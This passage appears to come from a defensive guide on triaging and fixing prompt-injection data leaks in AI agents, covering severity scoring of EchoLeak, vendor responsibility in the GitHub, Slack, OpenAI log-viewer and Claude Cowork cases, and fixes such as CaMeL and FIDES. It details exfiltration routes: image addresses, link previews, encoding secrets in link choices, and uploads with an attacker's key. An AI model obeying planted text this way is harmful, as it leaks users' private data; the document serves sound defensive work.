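Both official scores for EchoLeak use version 3.1, although version 4.0 came out in 2023. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, version 4.0 drops scope, and analysts score harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to "subsequent systems", meaning others affected through it. An analyst would still have to decide whether Marta's shared drive is part of the assistant's system or a subsequent one, but the separate scores would show readers where the analyst had placed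 the loss, which the word "Changed" doesn't.

User interaction can now be scored as None, Passive or Active. Passive covers normal use in which people don't realise they are helping an attack, while Active covers deliberate steps such as accepting a security warning. The question that set off EchoLeak fits Passive. Marta's request is slightly harder to score because she chose the attacker's file herself, but she had no reason to suspect it, so Passive still seems right.

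The other relevant change is to attack complexity, which in version 4.0 measures the effort needed to get around built-in defences. An analyst could therefore argue that EchoLeak's complexity was High because the attacker had to evade a classifier. A new property, Attack Requirements, covers conditions in the target that the attacker doesn't control. It can apply when an attacker may have to try several times, as with a model that follows the attacker's instructions only some of the time.

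Nobody should compare a version 4.0 score directly with a version 3.1 score, because the two versions calculate the number differently.

### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no metric for attack success rate. In version 3.1, the closest is attack complexity, where Low means that the attacker "can expect repeatable success". Low is reasonable for an injection that works on 40% of attempts, because an attacker who can easily send ten quotations can expect at least one to work. An analyst could still choose High because the injection isn't as repeatable as an SQL injection, and that would lower the score for Marta's leak from 6.5 to 5.3. The choice is harder at a 2% success rate, and either way the score won't show whether the rate is 2% or 20%.

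Repeated attempts matter even more when the attacker can prepare them in advance. RAG spraying raised the chance that Copilot would retrieve one of the planted passages, but EchoLeak would have received the same score if the attacker had been limited to one short email.

The score also doesn't reflect how much data the agent can reach. A conventional flaw in a supplier portal exposes the portal's records, but an agent may be able to read a mailbox, a shared drive and several years of chat, and one injection can direct it to any of them. Marta's leak would get the top confidentiality rating, High, whether it exposed one file of price limits or the entire drive. Version 4.0 has optional supplemental labels for whether an attack can be automated and whether the target holds concentrated resources, but they don't change the score.

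Marta's firm can adjust the score to its own circumstances. Under the version 3.1 formula, a score of 6.5 rises to 8.3 if the firm decides that losing confidential data would be catastrophic, and drops to 4.7 if the assistant can reach only material of little value. This helps, but the adjustment still barely reflects how much data an agent could take, because FIRST advises giving the type of data more weight than the volume.

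Another adjustment accounts for whether attack code exists and whether a fix is available. STAR Labs lowers the score for CVE-2025-59252 from 9.3 to 8.1 (9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95, rounded up) because Microsoft had released an official fix and no working attack code was known. That is a small drop for a flaw with a complete fix. It makes sense for a product that customers install, since many of them might still be running the old version. But when a company fixes a hosted service for everyone at once, the adjusted score greatly overstates what customers still have to do.

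FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding information about threats and the user's environment. For an agent leak, the developer also needs to report the attack's success rate, the data within reach and the number of exposed users alongside the score, because no CVSS adjustment provides them.

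### Microsoft's severity table for AI

Microsoft's separate severity table for AI systems starts with what the attacker achieves. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, with no user interaction. It is Important, one level lower, if the attack needs interaction, such as one or more clicks. Staff assessing reports also consider how easy the attack is.

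An analyst using this table doesn't have to argue about scope or integrity, but may still have to argue about user interaction, which now decides between the two levels by itself. The table's examples mention clicks but not questions. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical, even though a user had to ask a question before the attack could work. If Microsoft applied the same reasoning to Marta's leak, it would also be Critical.

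Microsoft doesn't grade the stolen data in its prompt injection rows, but it does in its severity table for online services. There, it puts data into four classes, with customer data in the highest, and rates many flaws by the class they expose. A developer could combine the two approaches to distinguish the theft of one unimportant document from the theft of a mailbox.

The AI table is a company policy, not a measured scale, and Microsoft has revised it. The first version, introduced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, but the current version explicitly excludes it. Both versions give the most weight to harm to people other than the attacker, which is the soundest part of the scheme and the easiest for another developer to copy.

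### OWASP's proposal

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a project to create an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. Starlog describes what seems to be an early version. It scores properties that CVSS lacks, including:

- how well the model resists hostile input;
- how sensitive the data is;
- how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be;
- how exposed the system is to attacks such as prompt injection;
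- ethical concerns such as bias and transparency.

The first two would help with Marta's leak. A rating for resistance to hostile input could reflect the success rate, and one for data sensitivity could reflect what the assistant can read. Bias matters in other AI systems but doesn't help an engineer decide how quickly to block an image request, and combining all these factors into a single number could hide the relevant ones. A longer list also gives analysts more to disagree about. Before relying on AIVSS, a developer should have several people score the same few leaks separately and see how closely they agree.

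Anthropic has proposed another scale modelled on CVSS and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale rates jailbreaks, so it wouldn't replace a score for stolen data.

### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which the analyst answers a few questions to arrive at an action, without calculating a score. In CISA's version, the actions range from keeping track of a flaw to dealing with it as soon as possible. The questions are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control or information it gives the attacker, how important the product is to the organisation's work, and how much harm the public could suffer.

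CISA answered the first three questions for EchoLeak. The GCVE record lists no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and a "total" technical impact. CISA left the last two questions open because they depend on who uses the product. A hospital and a small design studio could therefore start from the same published answers and choose different actions.

SSVC's question about automation deals with repeated attempts better than CVSS does. An attacker can write a program that sends thousands of emails, even if each one has to wait for someone to ask Copilot a question. SSVC also keeps its answers separate, so a reader can see why one flaw comes before another. But it has no question about success rate either, and it still relies on judgement. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first recorded EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial" on 11 June 2025 and had changed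 it to "total" by 14 June.

Many teams assess exploitation using EPSS, a daily estimate of the chance that someone will observe exploitation activity in the next 30 days. EchoLeak's estimate was about 0.1% in early July 2025. Later estimates were 11.3% on OpenCVE and 7.2% on GCVE. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in Copilot in May 2025, before any of these estimates, so the increase can't mean that Copilot's users were in more danger from it. A developer will learn more by searching its own logs for the planted text and for requests to the attacker's address.

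The argument for using SSVC on agent leaks is that its questions are relevant to them. The EchoLeak record doesn't show whether teams that use SSVC fix the right leaks first.

### Two reports in a different order

Suppose the company that makes Marta's assistant has two confirmed reports and only one engineer free. One report is about a new agent that sorts incoming mail without being asked, and the other is about Marta's leak.

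| | Mail-sorting agent | Marta's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | None | Required |
| Base score | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Order by base score | First | Second |
| Leaks in testing | 1 in 200 attempts | 12 in 30 attempts |
| People exposed | 30 testers, using invented mail | 40,000 customers, using real files |
| Is the method public? | No | Yes, another researcher has published it |
| Order by priority | Second | First |

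The mail-sorting agent has the higher base score because it needs no action from its user. But nobody can lose real data through it yet, so the company only has to fix it before launch. Marta's assistant is exposing customers now, so the engineer should work on it first. If 1,000 customers ask it to summarise a poisoned document and the 40% rate holds, about 400 will lose data.

The company should write down its reasons along with the order, because the reasons can stop being true. If it launches the mail-sorting agent to the same 40,000 customers without fixing the flaw, an attacker won't need anyone to ask for a summary. One planted email will rarely work, but if attempts are independent, 100 emails to the same person will have about a 39% chance of causing at least one leak. The mail-sorting agent would probably move to the top of the list on launch day, even though its base score would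 still be 7.5.

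## Working out which company must act

The engineer who takes on Marta's leak may find that her own company can't change the part that failed. Suppose her company's assistant runs on a second company's model, opens the shared drive through a third company's connector, and shows its answers in a fourth company's chat program. Marta's firm, the fifth, decided which folders the assistant could read. Each of the five could give the researcher a plausible reason why another should act.

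### Three questions for each stage

The company that receives the report can ask who controls each of the four stages of the leak, and who could stop the leak at that stage with an enforced control, which is a restriction in ordinary code that holds even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. It can also ask who is able to contact the people affected.

| Stage | Who controls it | Possible enforced control | Who can reach those affected |
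|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text enters the context | Assistant's developer; Marta's firm chooses the sources | Refuse all documents from outside the firm | Marta's firm |
| Model obeys | Model's developer | None; training only makes obedience less likely | Model's developer can reach the assistant's developer, but not Marta |
| Tool carries out the request | Connector's author; Marta's firm sets the permissions | Open only the file Marta named | Connector's author, through each firm's administrator |
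| Data leaves | Chat program's maker | Load no images from unknown sites | Chat program's maker |

The chat program's maker should act first, because it can stop this leak for all its users at very little loss to them. Making the assistant refuse outside documents would also work, but then Marta couldn't use it to read quotations. In the meantime, the assistant's developer can protect its own customers by stripping image addresses from answers before passing them on.

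This method identifies which company must act without deciding who is at fault. It could be unfair to a supplier that has to fix problems caused by careless customers, so there also needs to be a test for when the customer must act. A supplier can reasonably expect a customer to act if the customer had a setting that would have prevented the leak and the supplier had explained what could happen without it.

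### OpenAI's log viewer

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can read past conversations in a log viewer on OpenAI's website. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes an attack that succeeded in this viewer after the developer's application had blocked it.

PromptArmor built a mock version of the tools banks use to check customers' identities. One of its six sources contained planted text from the web. When a user asked a question, the model wrote an image address containing the customer's personal and financial details. A second model, which checked the answers, blocked this one and flagged it for review. A developer then opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's viewer, which loaded the image and so sent the details to the attacker.

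The application's builder had chosen the sources, so it controlled the first stage of the attack. It had also blocked the leak in its own interface, but it couldn't change OpenAI's website. OpenAI could protect every builder by not loading outside images in the logs. Both companies would have to help warn people, since OpenAI can contact the builders, but only a builder is likely to know how to reach the bank customers whose details were in a conversation.

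PromptArmor reported the flaw on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which screens reports for OpenAI. PromptArmor sent detailed steps and answered three rounds of questions, but the reviewers closed the report as "Not applicable" on 4 December. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and said it had not seen the original report. OpenAI reopened the case on 22 January 2026 and said a fix was under way.

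The reviewers' reasons aren't public, although PromptArmor acknowledges that injection reports are hard to classify. The reviewers could have argued that the builder let the planted text in and that OpenAI can't vet every builder's sources. That is true of the first stage, but OpenAI is still responsible for a viewer that undoes the builder's own defence, so its later position was right. A developer that hires outside reviewers should tell them which of its own pages display model output, and have one of its engineers check any report that shows data arriving at an outside server.

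### Link previews in messaging apps

Slack, Telegram and many other messaging apps fetch any web address in a message to show a title and a thumbnail. An agent that obeys planted text can write a link with its user's data in the address, and the app then sends that data to the server at that address without anyone clicking the link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* drew attention to this in February 2026.

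PromptArmor set up a website where people could test their own combinations of agent and app. OpenClaw, a popular agent, leaked data through Telegram under its default settings, though users could turn link previews off with one line in a configuration file. Apostol adds in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* that Microsoft Teams leaked data when used with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Volunteers identified many of the combinations, so the results show that several products leak data but not how common the leak is.

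PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let developers control previews, and it wants agent developers to use those controls or offer them to users. Apostol's summary places most of the responsibility on the apps. Neither account includes a reply from the companies that make the apps or the agents.

On Slack, whoever builds the agent bears most of the duty to act. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, reported Rehberger's observation that a program posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. Slack had therefore supplied an enforced control well over a year before PromptArmor's warning. OpenClaw's developers also had a way to turn previews off, and should have made that the default. A messaging app that offered no such setting would bear much more of the responsibility.

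### The GitHub connector

The case of GitHub's connector, which Willison used to illustrate his three conditions, is harder because most of those involved could have prevented the leak. For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers at Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, planted an issue in a test account's public repository. The account's owner asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to look at the open issues. The agent then read private repositories and opened a public pull request that revealed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

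Invariant says that the connector's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone can't solve the problem by changing its server. It recommends giving agents narrower permissions and limiting them to one repository per session. Invariant sells a product that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in a solution outside GitHub.

The flyingpenguin blog post *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* blames the customer instead. It argues that the user gave the agent too broad an access token (the credential that determines what the connector can reach) and approved its actions automatically. Claude Desktop asks for approval by default, but Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that approval protects people only if they check every detail, which becomes tiring when an agent takes many actions.

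GitHub does not appear to have replied publicly. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page by the developer of an auditing tool, reports finding no response and no CVE ID. It also says that someone filed a reproduction of the attack with GitHub in August 2025 and got no official answer.

GitHub changed the connector twice, but neither announcement mentioned Invariant. In August, GitHub (2025) began blocking calls that would expose passwords, keys and similar secrets in public repositories. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data, so the salary in Invariant's test would probably still have leaked. In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional "Lockdown mode" that hides text written in public repositories by anyone without push access, the right to change the code. A user had proposed nearly the same filter around the time of Invariant's report. DevClass called the idea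 crude because it would also hide useful contributions from strangers.

These changes show that Invariant placed too little responsibility on GitHub. GitHub can't protect an agent that picks up planted text elsewhere, such as on a web page. But in Invariant's test, the issue, the private files and the pull request all passed through GitHub's connector. Withholding the stranger's issue would have stopped the attack at the first stage. Users should still test the mode, because the December announcement names the tool that reads a single issue but not the one that lists issues, which Invariant's agent was using when it encountered the planted text.

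A narrower token would have prevented the leak, so the argument about the token is partly right. But many programmers work on both public and private code and want help with both. GitHub was in the best position to act first, because it could restrict the connector for everyone and contact every account holder. Anthropic could have enforced one repository per session in Claude Desktop, and customers could have narrowed their tokens.

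The same argument came up again in July 2026 over GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let an agent respond to issues automatically. Noma Labs planted an issue that made the agent copy a private file into a public comment. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma believed that no code change could fix this and proposed adding a warning to the documentation, which GitHub had not done. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) emphasizes the workflow's broad permissions more, and says GitHub's guidance already recommended granting as few permissions as possible.

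The customer bears more responsibility here, because somebody had to give the workflow access to other repositories. Still, GitHub runs both the workflow and the page where the comment appeared. It could stop any workflow triggered by a public issue from reading private repositories unless an administrator specifically allowed it.

Ordinary bugs in the same connector are easier to assign to a company. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) lists one in Lockdown mode, where the server used the first user's credentials to run checks for later users. The error was in GitHub's code, so only GitHub could fix it at the source.

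### One CVE ID or many

A CVE ID doesn't oblige anyone to fix a problem, but to decide how many IDs the problem needs, people have to say which product is at fault. The CVE Program's rules 4.2.13 and 4.2.14 cover shared causes.

| Situation | Rule | CVE IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code | 4.2.13 | One, which they share |
| Several products have the same fault in separate code, or the CNA can't tell whether they share it | 4.2.13 | One for each product |
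| Products use another product's functionality insecurely when a secure way exists, or may exist | 4.2.14 | One for each product known to be vulnerable |
| There is no secure way to use that functionality | 4.2.14 | One in total |

PromptArmor found that a starter chat program OpenAI gives to developers loaded external images unsafely. If ten companies copied that code into their products, the flaw should have one ID across all ten.

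Slack's previews fall under rule 4.2.14. Programs can turn them off, so Slack can be used securely, and each agent or connector that leaves them on needs its own CVE ID. A July 2025 decision fits this rule. CVE-2025-34072, which VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* credits to Rehberger, covers all default deployments of a Slack connector that Anthropic had written and since deprecated. The ID is for the connector, not Slack or the model. OpenCVE's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* (2025) shows that VulnCheck assigned it, not Anthropic.

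Suppose 200 agents use the same model and planted text can make all of them leak data. A single ID for the model would be correct only if nobody could use the model securely. No current model reliably ignores planted instructions, but a builder can still use one securely by keeping private data away from it or by blocking the ways the agent could send data out. The rule therefore favours a separate ID for each agent known to be vulnerable.

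Creating up to 200 records is reasonable because each would identify a product, its affected settings and its fix. This is consistent with NVIDIA's view that IDs should be assigned to applications, not models.

The rules don't define a "secure way", so companies could dispute whether one exists. The test in rule 4.2.14 is whether the model's functionality can be used securely at all. It isn't enough for the builder of an agent that has to email strangers to claim that no secure way exists for its purpose. If the CNA is unsure, it should still assign separate IDs. The model's developer would mostly receive IDs for its own products, such as a log viewer.

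Under rule 4.2.16, CNAs with overlapping responsibilities should work together to settle who assigns the ID. If they can't agree, the lowest-level organisation that oversees both decides. When a supplier that is a CNA learns of a vulnerability in a component it uses, and the component's supplier is also a CNA, it must notify that supplier and let it assign the ID first. An agent's builder in this position therefore can't close a report just by attributing the vulnerability to the model.

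The programme also limits how long a CNA can hold up an ID. If a vulnerability is already public and the appropriate CNA refuses to assign an ID or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an overseeing organisation must decide whether the vulnerability exists. The deadline applies only to assigning the ID, so the leak may stay open much longer.

### When an outside coordinator helps

A report can stall even when every company involved is telling the truth. The agent's builder says the model misbehaved, and the model's developer says the builder gave the model private data. The connector's author says the connector carried out an authorised request, and the platform says the customer set the permissions. To prevent this, the company that received the report should keep it open until another company agrees in writing to change a specific component by a set date. Meanwhile, the receiving company should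 apply whatever restrictions it can.

If nobody agrees on who must act, the researcher or any of the companies can ask an outside coordinator to help. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which CISA sponsors, contacts suppliers privately and can publish a warning if they don't respond. It published such a warning about MS-Agent, ModelScope's program for building agents. Planted text could make an agent built with MS-Agent run commands on its host computer and potentially steal data, because the program's list of forbidden commands was easy to evade.

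CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) records that the coordinator notified ModelScope on 15 January and had received no statement when it published on 2 March, 46 days later. There was no patch, but users got a CVE ID and advice from CERT/CC to give the agent only trusted or checked content, isolate it from the rest of the system, and replace the list of forbidden commands with a strict list of permitted ones.

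MS-Agent had one obvious owner, so the coordinator knew whom to contact but got no reply. A coordinator could be more useful when several companies have to change something, because it can share the evidence with all of them and agree on one publication date. Otherwise, the first company to announce its fix might reveal the attack while the others' customers are still exposed. In the GitHub case, a coordinator could have asked GitHub and Anthropic what each would change. In the log viewer case, a coordinator might have reached OpenAI's own engineers without PromptArmor having to publish an unfixed flaw.

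A coordinator can't order a company to fix anything or search its private logs. When one company controls the point where data leaves and is already working on a fix, a coordinator may only add delay. If a coordinator is needed, the researcher should send it the full trace, marked to show which company controls each stage.

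## Choosing a fix

An engineer could stop Marta's leak by training the model to ignore hidden instructions, limiting which files the assistant opens, or preventing the chat window from loading outside images. To compare these options, the engineer can assume that the model does everything the attacker wants and check whether the price limits still get out. If they don't, the fix is an enforced control that cleverer wording won't undo; otherwise, it only makes a leak less likely.

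| Fix | Does it hold if the model obeys the attacker? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off a feature, connector or outbound access | Yes | Users lose the feature |
| Closing the channel | Yes, for that channel | Some images, links or uploads stop working |
| Narrowing data access | Partly; the attacker can still take whatever is in reach | Users must choose files themselves |
| Keeping untrusted content apart from private data | Yes, if no model sees both | Tasks that need both become harder |
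| Tracking where data came from | Yes, if the labels and rules are right | A redesign, and some blocked tasks |
| Asking the user to confirm | Only if the user refuses in time | Interruptions |
| Training and filtering | No | Delays, and some wrongly blocked requests |

### Containing the leak on the first day

A lasting repair may take weeks, so the developer should first stop the leak by switching off as little of the product as possible. For Marta's assistant, that means blocking outside images from loading. If the engineer didn't yet know how the data was leaving, she could disconnect the shared drive instead. Customers would lose more features, but the assistant could no longer read the price limits, so it couldn't send them to anyone.

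Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers who let Claude read web pages, suggests that anyone worried about leaks disable the tool, restrict it to known safe domains, or cap the number of pages it fetches. Only disabling the tool rules out leaks through it. Restricting domains works only if the allowed sites can't be used to leak data, and Superhuman's leak went out through a Google address.

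A cap on fetches limits how much can leak. In Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, the model spelled out private facts by choosing links on a fake coffee shop's website. The blogger dyb calculates in *The Read-Only Lie* that each choice among a page's 27 links carried about 4.75 bits (log₂ 27). About 30 choices (143 bits) were enough for a name, an employer and a city. With a cap of five fetches, Claude would have used one to open the site and four to spell out four characters. But the attacker could have doubled that to eight characters by putting 729 links on each page, one for every pair of characters.

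Containment also has to cover answers the assistant has already written. If a saved answer contains an image address with the price limits in it, the chat window may request the image again whenever Marta reopens the conversation. The developer should therefore block outside images in the chat window as well as stop the model from writing new links to them.

Customers can sometimes act before the developer does. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak* (2025) reports that administrators of Notion, a program for shared notes and documents, can turn off its agents' web access entirely. A developer that builds such a switch in advance can tell customers to use it the day a report arrives.

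### Closing the channel

Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest of his three conditions to remove. That is plausible for office assistants, because people use them to work on private files and outside documents together but rarely need them to load images from unknown servers.

A developer can block such pictures with a content security policy, a list of the sites a page may load material from. The browser enforces the list whatever the model writes. Salesforce's list still included the lapsed domain that researchers had registered, so the company corrected the list. Salesforce also stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

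Lists of trusted sites have two weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at an approved address can end at the attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

OpenAI checks the exact address instead. A separate crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, records addresses that already exist on the public web. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has seen it. An address ending in Marta's price limits would fail this check, because nobody had published it before the attack. ChatGPT would then look for another site or show Marta a warning. The check also inconveniences people who use new pages or private links, because the crawler may not have recorded them.

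### How Claude lost the ability to follow links

Anthropic had a similar rule for the web-fetching tool that Paul attacked. As Willison (2026) explains, Claude could open an address if the user had typed it or the search tool had returned it. An exception also let Claude open links on pages it had already fetched, and Paul used that exception. Anthropic's documentation had listed it since September 2025, along with a warning about "residual risk".

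Software that checked each address separately found nothing wrong, because the private facts were encoded in the order in which Claude chose the addresses.

Anthropic removed the exception, so the tool no longer opens links it finds in fetched pages. Even a model that completely obeys Paul's page can't spell anything out by following its links. But as dyb points out, Claude also can't work through a list that spans several pages or follow the links in a product's documentation. A user can still paste in each address.

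dyb suggests a milder rule that would let Claude follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. This would restore much of what users lost, but it wouldn't protect someone who asked Claude about the fake coffee shop by name.

An attacker might try the same trick against OpenAI's check by publishing a full set of pages and waiting for the crawler to record them. Each address would then be public, but the model could still reveal a secret through which pages it requests and in what order. OpenAI limits its promise to data that leaks through "the URL itself" and doesn't discuss in its post a series of addresses that are each harmless alone. An engineer who adopts either rule should test sequences of requests as well as single ones.

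### Checking the account as well as the domain

Claude Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps them away from most of the user's files. Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program that originally checked each destination against a list of approved domains. Anthropic's API was on the list because the product can't work without it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, describes an attack through that approved domain. The user connected a folder of property files and uploaded a document that was supposed to help Claude analyse them. Hidden text in the document supplied the attacker's access key. Claude used the key to upload a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account. No step required human approval. Rehberger had reported the same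 route through the Files API in October 2025, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not closed it.

A domain check looks only at where a request is going. Uploads to the user's account and the attacker's account both go to the same Anthropic address, so both pass. The key attached to the request determines which account receives the file.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the repair. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the token issued to that machine for the session. It rejects requests that carry the attacker's key, even if the model has followed every planted instruction. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same to Anthropic's servers as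 requests from any other customer's program.

The drawback is small. A programmer couldn't call Anthropic's API from Cowork with a different key of their own, but few office workers would notice.

Anthropic now thinks of each approved domain as a "capability grant", because an attacker can use every function available there. Before approving a domain, an engineer should work out what a stranger with an account on it could do, such as store a file, submit a form or set up a redirect. Anthropic also notes that the established isolation software in its products held up, while its own custom proxy failed. The replacement is also custom software, so engineers should be just as suspicious of it.

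dyb argues that developers can't keep up by closing channels one at a time, because every new tool creates more of them. The post lists six security disclosures about Claude's products between October 2025 and July 2026 and treats each as a different channel. That overstates the case a little, since the Files API and Cowork attacks used the same upload route. An account check in 2025 that covered both products would probably have prevented the second leak. But the general worry is sound, and it is a good reason to limit what an attacker could take through a channel that nobody has found yet.

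### Narrowing what the assistant can read

Marta's assistant can open any file she can. The developer could let it open only the files she selects for a task. A model that obeyed the supplier's paragraph could then leak the quotation, which the supplier already has, but couldn't reach the price limits.

The restriction has to cover every tool, or the agent may get around it, as Antigravity's did through the command line. In Cowork, the virtual machine can access only two folders on the computer, the one the user has chosen and one containing Claude's settings. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. Anthropic warns that a shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must work out the file's real location before deciding whether to allow access.

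Coding agents often need credentials. Willison recommends giving them credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

Narrow access makes the assistant less convenient. Marta couldn't ask what the firm paid for valves last year unless she first found the right invoices. Narrow access also doesn't protect the files that a task requires. In the Cowork attack, the user had connected the loan estimates so that Claude could analyse them.

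### Keeping outside text apart from private data

The supplier's paragraph can't make the model leak the price limits if either one is kept out of the model's input. Meta applied this idea in its "Rule of Two" in October 2025, which says that an agent working without supervision should combine at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should start again with a clean context or have a person supervise it.

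Marta could follow the rule by summarising quotations in a session that has no access to the drive, and opening price files in another that reads nothing from outside. But if she pastes text from the first session into the second, it may include the planted paragraph. Memory shared between the sessions could also carry the paragraph across. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory can return each time the agent starts.

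Developers can also separate text within a single task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. It starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could cause harm.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
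|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what a planned email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
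| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Distort the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Distort the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

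CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose Marta asks her assistant to summarise the quotation and email the summary to her manager. Before it sees the quotation, the model writes a short program that opens the file, has a second model without tools summarise it, and emails the result to the manager.

The supplier's paragraph can't add a step that opens the price file. It could make the second model put an outside image in the summary, but that model never receives the price limits, so the image's address couldn't contain them. The paragraph could also make the summary give a false price. Marta's manager might then make a bad purchase, even though no data had leaked.

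These patterns limit the tasks an agent can perform. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that limit because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. The limit matters little for a narrow product, but it may remove the main reason people buy a general-purpose assistant.

### Tracking where data came from

A buyer like Marta will often want to compare a quotation with the firm's price limits, so some part of the system has to read both. In that case, the developer can label the data and check the labels before any of it leaves the system, which security engineers call information-flow control.

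Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design called FIDES. Suppose Marta asks whether the quotation is within the price limit and wants the answer emailed to her manager. FIDES could handle the request as follows:

1. The software labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Marta's request is trusted. The quotation is untrusted. The price file is trusted, but only the purchasing team may read it.
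2. A tool opens both files. Their contents would make the main model's context untrusted and confidential, so FIDES stores them in variables. The main model sees only the variables' names.
3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to compare the two prices. The software forces the second model to answer yes or no. The planted paragraph can make the answer wrong, but there is no room in it for an instruction.
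4. The software gives the answer a label based on both files. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both files may read the result. The developer can make an exception that lets the agent act on a plain yes or no.
5. The main model requests an email to the manager. Before sending it, ordinary code checks the labels. The manager belongs to the purchasing team, so the email goes out. An email to the supplier would fail the same check.

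The last step applies a rule stated in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that a tool may send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it. The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so even if the main model had somehow read the planted paragraph and obeyed it, the code would still block the price limits from being sent to the supplier.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks and injection attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the set. With the policy checks switched off, every design they tested, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks. The protection therefore came from the checks, and the variables mainly let the agent finish more work while the checks were on.

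An ordinary agent can also use labels, but once it reads the quotation its whole context becomes untrusted, and the checks may stop it from sending even a harmless email. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic design using GPT-4o and 16% more using o1, both older OpenAI models. With the checks off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Neither comparison measures the full effect of replacing an unprotected agent with a protected one, which a developer would have to test on its own customers' tasks.

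Some tasks remain difficult. If Marta asks the agent to do everything on today's to-do list, it must read the list to choose its next step, and a stranger may have added an item. The developer can relax the rules for such tasks in two ways, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes as endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification, which lets restricted data out. An attack might succeed wherever the developer makes either kind of exception.

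The labels and policies also have to cover everything that can send data out. If the developer covers email but overlooks the image requests that Marta's chat window makes, an answer shown there could still leak the price limits.

Newer designs try to allow some of the blocked tasks. According to the same survey, Prudentia plans its work around the restrictions and treats permission to trust data separately from approval to take an action. Multi-CaMeL extends the approach to groups of agents, passing trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels so that one agent doesn't mistake another's data for an instruction.

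### Asking the user to confirm

Ordinary code can display a confirmation prompt even when the model obeys an attacker. But the protection then depends on a person, who may not read or understand the request.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so this isn't an error rate, but the company says people paid less attention as they saw more prompts. It then put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, which reduced prompts by 84%. Enforced controls can therefore make confirmation work better, because people have fewer prompts to review and more reason to read each one.

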